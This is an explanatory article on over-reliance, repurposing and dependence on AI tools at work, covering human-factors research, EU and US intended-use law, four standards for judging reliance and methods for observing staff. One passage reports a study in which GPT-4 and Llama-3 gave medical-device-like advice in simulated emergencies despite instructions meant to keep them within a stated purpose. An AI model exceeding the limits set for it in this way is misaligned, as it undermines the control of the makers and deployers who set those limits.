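# Over-reliance on AI tools at work: how to find unintended uses, unchecked output and dependence by observation

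## What over-reliance, repurposing and dependence are

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means acting on an AI system's output, or leaving work to the system, more than its performance justifies. In workplaces, it tends to occur alongside two related problems: staff use AI tools for tasks nobody planned for, and they come to need the tools. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, observed over-reliance and declining skill in process plants and aircraft cockpits decades before chatbots such as ChatGPT brought these problems to desk work.

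An invented case helps distinguish the terms. An analyst at a food distributor is finishing a board paper on whether to build refrigerated warehouses. She asks the company's chatbot for the size of the national cold-storage market and gets "£3.4 billion, growing at about 6% a year". She pastes that into the paper and sends it without opening any other source. The trade association's annual survey puts the market at £2.1 billion.

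When she pastes the figure, she relies on the chatbot. Reliance is behaviour, either acting on AI output or leaving part of a task to the system, so a colleague could observe it. Trust is her attitude towards the chatbot, which a colleague can't see and might guess wrongly. She may think the tool is usually right, or she may think it is hopeless with numbers and paste the figure anyway because the paper is due at four.

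Over-reliance is relying on a tool more than a stated standard justifies (the next section discusses how to set the standard). Its clearest form is accepting wrong output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also counts delegating work to a system when that is undesirable as over-reliance. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, for example when an analyst throws out or rebuilds a chatbot's figure that was good enough to use.

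If the £3.4 billion figure had been correct, the analyst would have pasted it just as fast, and the board would have had a sound number by luck. This is why Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, favour a demanding idea of good reliance, in which the person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get most answers right without showing that they can tell the difference. Agreement with the system doesn't prove reliance either, because if the analyst already remembered £3.4 billion from an old slide, her paper would match the chatbot's output even though she may not have relied on it at all.

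If the company bought the chatbot for drafting emails and summarising meetings, that is the chatbot's intended use, meaning the purpose, users and conditions that the maker or the deploying organisation names for a system. The phrase also has a legal meaning, which is covered later. Repurposing is the use of a system for a task, a user group or a level of risk outside its intended use, such as asking this chatbot for market data. A workaround is a way of getting a job done despite a limit in a tool, a rule or a procedure. For example, if the chatbot refuses spreadsheets, the analyst might retype forty rows into the chat window. She depends on the tool if she does the job markedly worse, or cannot do it, when the service goes down on the morning of the next board paper. The company also depends on it if it has cancelled its market database in the meantime.

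Each of these can happen without the others. If the company had bought the chatbot for market research and trained her to use it, the over-reliance would have been just as bad, but an audit of permitted uses would have found nothing wrong. If the tool were still meant for drafting emails, but she had opened the trade survey before pasting anything, found the £2.1 billion figure and cited the survey, she would have repurposed the tool without over-relying on it. The company might still object for another reason, such as her typing confidential plans into the chat window.

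Dependence can also occur without over-reliance, and over-reliance without dependence. An analyst might verify every number and yet, after a year, be unable to structure a board paper without the chatbot's outline. Another might paste in a wrong figure the first time she opens the tool, even though she could have found the right one in the library in ten minutes. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish single failures of judgement from a pattern of substituting the system for one's own thinking, and they note that either can arise alone. Workarounds vary most. Feeding a long report to an approved summariser in pieces is a workaround that serves the intended use. But if a company rule requires a source beside every figure, and the analyst asks the chatbot for a source and pastes it in without opening it, she has worked around the check.

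### Where the ideas come from

Dependence is the oldest of the three worries. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by. Designers who thought operators unreliable automated whatever they could and left operators the rest, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed. Automation undermines both jobs. Manual skill fades without practice, so a formerly experienced operator who has been watching screens may now be an inexperienced one, and has to take over just when the plant is malfunctioning and needs more skill than usual. The operator also lacks knowledge of the plant's current state. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator who must respond quickly to a fault doesn't have that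 time.

Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it made better decisions than the operator, and then asked the operator to judge those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A manager who signs off an AI-written analysis in a field she doesn't know is in much the same position.

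Bainbridge also suspected in that paper that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. A team can therefore look safe for years while it relies on older members' skills that newer members aren't learning. The paper also includes an anecdote about an automated plant whose operators went back to running the process by hand at night unless managers stayed to watch them. Someone who visited only during the day shift would have seen no sign of this.

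In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for discussing automation. "Use" means switching automation on or off by choice. "Misuse" means over-reliance, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. "Disuse" means neglecting automation that could help, and they traced much of it to false alarms. "Abuse" means that designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it. To most people today, "misusing" a chatbot suggests using it for the wrong job, which is repurposing, but misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense can occur in the job a machine was built to do. Their concept of abuse also places some of the responsibility on designers and managers. If the food distributor closed its research desk when it bought the chatbot, management is partly responsible for the analyst's unchecked figure.

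Psychologists working on aviation attributed over-reliance to automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition, in which people use automated cues as a shortcut in place of vigilant searching and thinking. The definition separates two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong suggestion, as the analyst did with the market figure. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. If she asks the chatbot to proofread her paper and overlooks a wrong date because it flagged nothing, she makes an omission error that leaves no AI text on the page.

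*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses a cognitive-heuristic account and an overtrust account of what causes automation bias. The difference matters in practice because a person can take a shortcut without thinking highly of the tool.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed the research on trust. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They treated reliance as behaviour that may follow from trust. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. They gave examples of both too much reliance and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed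 to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits.

On this account, trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do, and specific to each function. The analyst has no reason to believe a chatbot's market data just because it writes excellent emails. Repurposing could plausibly lead to over-reliance when trust spreads from one function to another in this way.

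Lee and See report a result that should make anyone wary of using questionnaires to find over-reliance. In a 1993 experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of automation failures when the machine's reliability stayed constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. This is a single experiment under one condition, but it shows that people's stated attitudes to automation can differ greatly from their behaviour.

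Repurposing has been studied separately, and more favorably, in research on how groups use software. In *The Appropriation of Interactive Technologies*, Dourish (2003) used "appropriation" for the way people adopt and adapt a technology and fit it into their working practice, which includes changing its settings and using it for purposes its designers never had in mind. He considered this a regular part of working together. For example, computer filing systems offer little beyond nested folders, so people use a document's location and name to record its owner, status, topic and destination. Dix (2007), in *Designing for Appropriation*, adds that ethnographies (studies in which a researcher observes people in their own setting) often show users adapting technology in ways its designers never envisaged, sometimes deliberately against the designers' intentions. He notes that many regard this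 as a good thing, because no design is ever complete. An observer who finds an unplanned use of a chatbot has learned something about how people work, and that use may be dangerous or may be the most useful one in the workplace.

### What chatbots and agents changed

Most research on reliance uses a set-up from studies of human advice, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and accepts or rejects it. This suits a system that labels a loan application risky or safe. Ibrahim and colleagues explain why it does not work for chatbots, and the board paper illustrates most of their reasons.

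The analyst's real session would run to many turns. She might ask for an outline, then arguments in favour of building, then the market size, then a more persuasive opening paragraph. If she gets suspicious at the end and deletes the £3.4 billion, the paper still opens with a "rapidly growing market", a phrase and an angle that came from the chatbot at turn two. No single turn in the session can be identified as the recommendation. She also relies on only part of the output, keeping the argument but doubting the number and rewriting the style, and one answer may contain both a correct growth rate and a wrong total. Some of the output can't be compared with a right answer, because there isn't one for questions such as how strongly a paper should make its case.

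Chatbot errors also look different from those of a faulty gauge, which may stick or flicker. A chatbot states an invented figure in the same fluent and often confident prose as a true one, so readers can't judge accuracy by polish. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to detect as systems improve, because the output as a whole grows more convincing. Bainbridge had made a similar point about industrial plants: the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

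Intended use is also harder to define for a tool that can do many things. A general-purpose chatbot accepts almost any request, unlike a spell-checker, which nobody can repurpose to estimate a market. The chatbot's maker may also describe its purpose so broadly that the analyst's question falls within it. Whether she has repurposed the tool then depends on what her company bought it for and what it told her, and many companies have never written that down.

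With agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal by themselves, the analyst no longer even has to paste text. She asks for a market section and receives four finished pages. The agent has chosen the survey and the year, and decided whether "cold storage" includes ice-cream vans. She never got to accept or reject those choices. Over-reliance here lies mainly in what she delegated and how she checked the result. Her position is similar to that of Bainbridge's operator, who monitors an automated plant.

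### Scripted tasks and ordinary work

Most of the measured evidence on over-reliance comes from scripted tasks, in which researchers choose the job, supply the tool and often plant the errors. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a careful recent example. The researchers gave 77 people three tasks: a quiz, an article to summarise and a trip to plan. They planted plausible falsehoods in the chatbot's answers and defined over-reliance as the extent to which those falsehoods affected the participants' final work. They also set the time limit so that participants would need the chatbot to finish, and told them to use it.

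That design can measure whether people catch errors, but it cannot show that a sales team has started using a meeting summariser to assess job applicants, because the participants never decide what the tool is for. A session of an hour and a half is also too short to produce dependence that grows over months. Other studies script the interaction more tightly. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants saw one answer to each factual question, which the researchers had prepared in advance, and could not ask follow-up questions.

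Raees and Papangelis found such limits throughout the 22 experiments they reviewed. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven simulated the AI. In twenty, participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. Researchers like this procedure because it shows them what the advice changed. But the analyst asked the chatbot before she had any figure of her own. Having people decide first is already a remedy for over-reliance, and her office doesn't have it.

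Real stakes are the hardest thing to reproduce in a scripted task, and it isn't obvious in which direction this distorts the result. *ChatBench* (2025) recruited workers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and concedes that people might behave differently in the real world. The workers answered 13 questions in a row, with no colleague interrupting and nobody waiting for the results. They may well check less than they would at work, because their answers have no consequences there. They may also check more, because they know that someone is studying them and, in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, because they were warned that their pay might fall if they didn't take it seriously.

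Holding people accountable doesn't reliably make them check automated output. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline-style "glass cockpit" pilots fly simulated flights and made some of them accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This finding came from a post hoc analysis and may only reflect that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more. Either way, the experimenters could not make pilots feel accountable by telling them they were.

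Scripted tasks have a known right answer and give researchers control over causes, both of which are hard to match by observation. Somebody watching the food distributor's analyst paste £3.4 billion cannot tell that the figure is wrong unless they look up the survey themselves. Control over causes allowed Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, to compare people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended decisions. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that there were 80 student volunteers, half of them with the aid. The volunteers without it outperformed those who had a very reliable but imperfect one.

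*Automation*, a report on the same line of research, compared people with and without an aid on identical events. It found that people with the aid did modestly better when it made no error, and that the harm came when it failed. This comparison let the researchers attribute the omission errors to the aid's presence and rule out general carelessness.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both effects in an experiment where participants prescribed with correct software alerts, incorrect ones or none. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did without the software. Hospital records alone would be unlikely to yield these figures, because wards differ in workload, staff and patients, and no record contains the same prescription written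 without the software.

Anyone who wants to know how far a scripted result carries over to a particular office needs to compare the same people working on the same material in both settings. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) did this in radiology. In a laboratory, nine experienced radiologists rated mammograms they had already read in the clinic, so that the researchers could compare each reader's performance in the two settings. An employer could do something similar with old board papers, provided it had first observed what the analysts use the chatbot for.

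## Setting the standard before looking

Someone who spent a week beside the food distributor's analyst would see her use the chatbot dozens of times, but couldn't tell from watching alone which uses were a problem. Before the first visit, an observer needs a written statement of what the tool is for, to separate intended from unintended uses, and a written rule for deciding when reliance is too much. An observer who chose the rule after seeing the results could choose one to condemn or clear anybody, and staff could fairly complain that nobody had told them about it.

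### What the law means by intended use

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes the provider of a system, which develops it and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it at work. In the board-paper example, the provider is the company that makes the chatbot and the deployer is the food distributor. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends for it, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as specified in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. An observer can look this up, and should read the sales page as carefully as the manual because both help define the intended purpose.

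Article 3 also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. "Misuse" here is close to repurposing, whereas Parasuraman and Riley used the word for over-reliance. The two meanings can overlap because the intended purpose includes conditions of use. If the chatbot's instructions require users to verify every figure before publishing it, publishing an unverified one is arguably misuse under the Act, even at a company that bought the chatbot for market research.

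White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), a law firm's guide, objects that the definition of misuse doesn't specify whether the provider's, the deployer's or a third party's intention counts. Read alongside the definition of intended purpose, it seems to mean the provider's. The harder problem is that a deployer can change a system's intended purpose and thereby take on a provider's legal duties.

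CEELM's *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, an article for business lawyers, describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant, but someone in a company screens CVs with it anyway. On the article's reading, that changes Copilot's intended purpose for the company. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use, so the employer could become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. One lawyer in the article calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb". It is less clear whether one recruiter acting against company policy would be enough to make the employer a provider.

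The EU AI Act's definitions already apply, but the rules that give them most of their practical effect do not. The Act's general provisions took effect on 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

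In the United States, federal law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. According to *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, an opinion piece from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may infer that intention from any relevant source, including the product's design, how it is distributed and what the maker knows about how customers use it. Observations of real use can therefore become evidence of what the maker intended, whereas under the EU definition an observer learns the intended use mainly by reading the maker's documents.

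### Tools with no narrow purpose

Both definitions work well for a machine that does one thing. But the maker of a general-purpose chatbot may present it as useful for almost everything and then exclude risky uses in the terms of service.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose would include high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough to exclude a use that the provider's examples or product positioning promote. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind anyone even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but their reasoning is still useful to an observer. A company has not really excluded the use of its chatbot for market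 data if it forbids this on page 40 of a policy and then demonstrates it at the staff training day.

Users can also move a system away from its purpose one request at a time. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, imagine a language model that helps general practitioners decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. Its maker intends it for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms, and not for emergency care. One doctor asks it to examine an X-ray for suspected cancer. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, which extends its use to patients with any kind of lung disease. Neither doctor has tampered with the system. Under EU medical-device law, makers are expected to define the intended use first and estimate the risks from there, so Onitiu and colleagues propose that makers of these models work backwards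 from the likely users, tasks and hazards.

A maker might try to keep a model to its intended purpose by giving it instructions. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested this in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output* (2025), which Weissman described in an interview with Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. They took their criteria from FDA guidance on when decision-support software counts as a device. Posing as a clinician, they gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 a medical case, asked for advice, and asked again as the patient's condition changed. They also gave the models one or more examples of answers that would keep software outside the device category. They ran every combination of inputs five times because the same prompt can produce different answers.

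Both models still gave device-like advice across many clinical settings, especially in emergencies. For a probable cardiac arrest, both recommended calling the emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do, but both also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested inserting an intravenous catheter. The cases were simulated and newer models have since replaced these two, so the study doesn't show how a hospital's current chatbot behaves. It does show that telling a model to stay within a purpose may not keep it there, so an observer shouldn't treat a line in a system's instructions as proof that nobody is using it for something else.

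The argument reached consumer products in January 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. The service explains test results, helps people prepare for appointments and draws on medical records that users upload. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, "It is not intended for diagnosis or treatment." Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, who wrote the Petrie-Flom Center piece, argue that the FDA could still regulate the product despite this statement. They reason that people will ask it about a lingering cough to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor, and that if a product has no guardrails against such questions, that use is part of its design.

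Their prediction about users is plausible, but the inference from it to intent is weaker. Almost any general chatbot answers questions about coughs, so if failing to block a use were enough to show intent, nearly all of them would be medical devices. ChatGPT Health's name and use of medical records make the case against it stronger than the case against an ordinary chatbot.

Regulators have not settled the matter. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. It received hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Much of the disagreement is about who should be accountable for the tools. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want the makers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate their products, according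 to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has any authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, as Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports.

The framework in the FDA's paper is useful in any office. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes its two axes as how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby that wants lighter and clearer rules, supports the approach in principle. An observer could place each task at the food distributor on the same axes. A chatbot that suggests a subject line scores low on both. An agent that places orders with suppliers by itself scores high on independence, and a market figure in a board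 paper scores high on consequence even though a person pasted it in.

For most office chatbots, the maker's documents will permit nearly any use, so the employer has to write the statement of intended use. It can be short, but it should name the tasks, the people who may use the tool for them, the material they may put in, where the output may go, and any required checks. For the analyst, a statement like this would be enough to classify the £3.4 billion figure: "Analysts may use the chatbot to draft and edit board papers. Every figure must come from a source the analyst has opened."

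Staff will also do things the statement doesn't mention, as Dourish and Dix would expect, and the observer should record those as unplanned rather than forbidden. If the employer has no statement, the observer can ask managers and staff separately, before the visit, what they think the tool is for, and report any differences between their answers. It would be unfair to write a rule after the visit and count violations of it.

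### Four standards for too much reliance

Even if the analyst used the chatbot for a permitted task, she may have relied on it too much. An observer can judge that by whether the output was wrong, whether checking it would have been worth the effort, whether she still understands her work, or whether she would approve of her reliance on it after thinking it over.

The simplest of these standards is to count any acceptance of wrong output as over-reliance. Liu and colleagues used a version of this when they traced planted falsehoods into participants' finished work. Observers need to know the right answer, but they don't have to guess what the person was thinking. Two observers who check the £3.4 billion figure against the trade survey will agree about it.

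Judging over-reliance by whether the accepted output was wrong makes the verdict depend on luck. Suppose two analysts each accept one figure from a tool that is right 999 times in 1,000, and one of them gets a wrong figure. They behaved identically, but only one would count as over-relying. This is a serious objection to judging a person on one decision, so a wrong number in one board paper is a reason to look at more board papers. The objection is much weaker over several hundred decisions. If those include enough wrong figures, the share a person accepts shows a good deal about how she checks, especially when compared with the share of correct figures she rejects.

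### What a check is worth

Checking takes time, and nobody checks everything. A cost standard counts it as over-reliance when a person skips a check that would have been worth doing. Let *p* be the chance that the output contains an error, *d* the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the person pays *c* for certain and still loses *L* whenever there is an error that the check misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Subtracting the second from the first leaves *p* × *d* × *L* − *c*. The check pays when

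*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a purchasing clerk at an American machine-parts firm has a chatbot summarise supplier contracts, and 2% of the summaries misstate something that matters. Checking a summary against the contract costs $20 of her time and catches half of those errors. On a large contract, where a mistake would cost $5,000, the check has an expected saving of 0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $50, so she should do it. On a small order, where a mistake would cost $500, the expected saving is only $5, less than the cost of the check. The check breaks even when a mistake would cost $2,000.

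If the clerk handles 1,000 small orders without checking, about 20 summaries will be wrong and the firm will lose about $10,000. Checking all 1,000 would cost $20,000 and prevent only half that loss, so by the cost standard she is right not to check. An auditor who counts wrong output will still record about 20 cases of over-reliance.

The kind of check also matters. Rereading the summary to see if it sounds sensible might cost only $2, but an invented clause can sound as sensible as a real one. If rereading catches one error in twenty, it saves $5 on the $5,000 contract, a net gain of $3, compared with $30 for opening the contract.

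*p* is the quantity people are most likely to get wrong, because it depends on both the tool and the task. Suppose an employer tests two models on factual questions. Of the questions it failed to get right, one model answered 60% wrongly and declined to answer the rest. The other model answered only 4% of its failed questions wrongly and declined to answer the rest.

These rates leave out every question that the model answered correctly, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean that the model is wrong more than half the time. The share of all answers that are wrong is the rate multiplied by the share of questions the model can't answer. The table shows this calculation for three invented tasks, using the two assumed rates.

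| Questions the model answers correctly | Wrong answers at a 60% rate | Wrong answers at a 4% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (obscure facts) | 30% | 2% |
| 90% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 99% (common knowledge) | 0.6% | 0.04% |

Suppose the clerk now asks the tool about obscure customs rules, and the same $20 check catches half the errors. Even if a mistake would cost only $500, checking the tool that guesses often is worthwhile, because the expected saving is $75. For the tool that seldom guesses, the expected saving is $5, which is less than the cost of the check. Real tools also differ in how many questions they can answer correctly, and their error rates may change from one subject to another. A test of remembered facts is also a poor guide to how often a tool will misread a pasted-in contract, so an employer needs error rates from its own tasks.

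All four inputs are guesses, often made by the person who would rather not check. The clerk may think of *L* as one late-delivery penalty and forget that she copies the same summary into thirty orders. She may also leave out losses to a supplier or a customer. The estimate should include everyone's losses, and someone other than the clerk can make it. The calculation rarely needs exact values, though. For the $500 order, checking saves money only if the error rate is above $20 ÷ (0.5 × $500), or 8%. If nobody at the firm believes the rate is that high, they can skip the check without agreeing on an exact figure.

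Checking also provides the information used in the formula. A firm that stops checking small orders because *p* is 2% will not notice when an update to the tool raises it to 10%. A random sample of small orders is therefore worth checking, even though each check is expected to cost more than it saves.

### Understanding and endorsement

Neither of these standards covers the effect on the person using the AI. The analyst might produce a year of accurate board papers, with little harm done by leaving each one unchecked, and end the year not knowing how to estimate a market. By a third standard, she over-relies on AI if she can no longer explain, change or defend work she is responsible for. When a board member asks why cold storage should grow at 6% a year, she should be able to answer without opening the chatbot. Researchers have tested programmers for the same ability by asking them about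 code they had just produced with AI.

Medical regulation already has a similar standard. One factor in the FDA guidance that Weissman and his colleagues used is whether a clinician understands the basis for a recommendation. The guidance is also based on the assumption that no clinician can adequately review a recommendation in a time-critical emergency. Weissman told Penn LDI that the guidance doesn't clearly define either idea, and anyone trying to observe "understanding" in an office may have the same problem.

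People have always relied on work they don't understand. A finance director can reasonably sign accounts that include a pension liability she couldn't calculate, because the actuary understands the calculation and will answer for it. With a chatbot's market analysis, there may be nobody who does either. So the standard should require that somebody in the organisation understands the work, in particular whoever has to take over when the tool fails, as Bainbridge's plant operators had to. Before the study, the employer can list what each job requires a person to explain or do unaided, so that the observer doesn't end up testing staff on whatever the observer happens to know.

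The fourth standard leaves the judgement to the person relying on the tool. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, describes how the company wants them to behave. It defines acceptable forms of reliance as "those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The document treats the case differently if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude is meant to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

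Under this standard, the same use of a chatbot can be judged differently for different people. A trainee analyst who wants to become good at market research has a reason to regret handing it to the chatbot, while a warehouse manager who needs one market figure a year does not. The shortcut might be bad for the trainee even if it is accurate, cheap and well understood, and the other three standards could not explain why.

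It is also the hardest to observe. Someone who has just saved an hour is likely to approve of how she saved it, and someone who has lost a skill may have stopped caring about it. A user also can't endorse on behalf of other people. The analyst may be happy with her unchecked £3.4 billion, but that doesn't help the company that builds the warehouse. Askell and Carlsmith wrote their sentence for a company that sells the tool, to guide a model's conduct towards users rather than to help employers assess staff.

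An observer can make the standard more demanding by asking staff twice. Before the tool arrives, staff write down which parts of their work they want to stay good at. Some months later, they see a record of which of the tool's output they accepted, how much of that was wrong and what they can still do alone. They then say whether they would carry on in the same way. An answer given after seeing that record is much closer to reflection than a satisfaction survey score. It still doesn't cover losses to others, which belong in *L*.

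### A case that divides them

The purchasing clerk asks the chatbot to write a short program that lists invoices the firm has paid twice. Her employer allows this. She runs the program every month, glances at the list and sends it to the accounts department. In March it misses a $400 duplicate because the supplier spelled its name two ways, and the firm never gets the money back. Suppose a miss like this happens in one month out of fifty, and that checking the list against the ledger would cost $20 each time and catch half of these misses.

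She over-relied by the first standard, because she accepted wrong output. She did not over-rely by the cost standard, because the expected saving from checking was 0.02 × 0.5 × $400 = $4. She over-relied by the standard of understanding, because she has no idea how the program compares names and couldn't have guessed that spelling would matter. The observer then shows her the March list and asks whether she would do the same again. She says she would, because she has never wanted to learn programming and the program saves her a day a month. Her reliance is therefore acceptable by the fourth standard.

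More observation won't settle which of the four verdicts is right, because each correctly answers a different question. If the firm wants to know how much money it is losing to errors, it should count wrong output. If it is deciding whether to require a monthly check, it should use the cost standard, which says the check isn't worth requiring. A manager planning for the clerk's holidays needs to know that nobody understands the program. The clerk's own view matters most when the firm is deciding whether to offer her training. The observer should therefore write down beforehand which decision the study is meant to inform, use the standard that fits that decision, and record the other three verdicts as well.

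The verdicts can also change while the clerk's behaviour stays the same. In April the firm takes on a supplier whose invoices are for $5,000. If the program is just as likely to miss one of those, the monthly check now saves $50 on average, and the clerk who skips it is over-relying by the cost standard too.

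## Watching people work to find repurposing and workarounds

Once the food distributor has written down what its chatbot is for and how much reliance is too much, an observer can watch people work. A record of what the analyst typed into the approved chatbot wouldn't show that she also used another chatbot on her phone, whether she opened the trade survey, or why she retyped forty rows of a spreadsheet by hand. Someone sitting beside her could see the first two and ask about the third. An observer can watch only one person at a time, though, so fieldwork is good for finding out what kinds of use exist and how they come about, but poor for counting them.

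### Choosing people and moments

An observer with two weeks should start with work where a mistake would be expensive, such as board papers and large supplier contracts. The observer shouldn't let managers choose the team, because they will tend to offer their best-organised one. It helps to include a few people who have the tool but avoid it, and people who receive AI-assisted work, since they may be the ones checking it. Moments such as the day before a deadline, the arrival of a new feature, or an outage are worth planning for.

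One visit soon after a tool arrives isn't enough. In *Not Just Novelty*, Long, Gero and Chilton (2024) gave 12 PhD-level computer scientists a seven-step GPT-4 tool for writing the opening post of a Twitter thread about their research. Each participant used it ten times over three weeks. The researchers logged all 120 sessions, collected a survey after nearly every one and held 36 interviews. In the early sessions, several participants followed the steps as given or picked from the suggestions with little editing. Eleven later said they had come to understand the tool, after about four sessions on average. By the end, ten felt they had settled on their own version of the workflow, having rewritten its prompts to keep the answers relevant, steer the style or save time.

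The twelfth participant worked in theoretical computer science. The tool built each post around an everyday use of the topic. His topics had no obvious everyday uses, so he tried to make the tool produce analogies instead, and he thought the results were promising. This is a modest example of repurposing, because he was still writing the same kind of post, and the researchers had chosen the task and were paying him for it. But an observer who came only on the first day would have missed it. At the food distributor, a second visit a month after the first would be a sensible minimum.

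### Four ways of watching

Shadowing means following someone through ordinary work and saying as little as possible. It suits a first visit, when the observer doesn't yet know what to ask, and work that can't be interrupted, such as a call with a customer. But much checking happens in people's heads, where the observer can't see it. If an analyst looks at a figure such as £3.4 billion for five seconds and moves on, the observer can't tell whether she compared it with a figure she remembers or didn't check it at all.

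In contextual inquiry, the observer sits with the analyst while she does her own work, asks about what she has just done, and offers an interpretation for her to correct. This is the best method for learning why people use a tool in an unplanned way, and it should probably fill most of the two weeks. Asking "You deleted the second paragraph. What was wrong with it?" will get a fuller answer than asking "Do you check what the chatbot gives you?", without revealing what the observer is counting. If the observer keeps asking "Did you check that?", the analyst will start checking more than she usually does.

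In a diary study, people record their AI use as it happens, for a week or longer. An entry should take less than a minute and cover the task, the tool, what the person did with the answer and, if possible, a screenshot. Diaries suit uses that are rare, scattered across the day or outside the office. People forget entries, get tired of writing them and leave out whatever embarrasses them, so the observer should collect the entries daily and discuss them with each person while they still remember the details.

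In autoethnography, a researcher studies their own working life as a full member of an organisation, drawing on field notes, old emails and memory. They can describe things that an outsider would rarely be allowed to see, such as a quarrel over who may approve a project. The drawback is that the same person does the work, explains it and judges it.

With any of these methods, the observer should also collect artefacts of the work. At the food distributor, these might be drafts, chat histories, the finished board paper, and the list of favourite prompts taped to a monitor. Before staff agree to take part, they should know who will read the notes. If managers will see names, people will move the behaviour the observer wants to see to their phones.

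### Recording each use

Notes from two weeks of observation are hard to compare unless each AI use has its own line with the same four entries. The invented lines below are for the analyst, whose company allows analysts to draft and edit board papers with the chatbot but requires them to take every figure from a source they have opened.

| Task | Does it fit the written purpose? | What she checked | What happened to the output |
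|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the size of the cold-storage market | No, she opened no source | Nothing visible | She pasted it in unchanged |
| Asks for a shorter version of her own paragraph | Yes | Compared it with her original | She kept two of the three sentences |
| Retypes forty rows of sales data and asks for a trend | The rule doesn't mention it | Recalculated two rows | She described the trend in the paper |
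| Asks for arguments against building | Yes | Read them once | She used none, then added a paragraph on energy costs an hour later |

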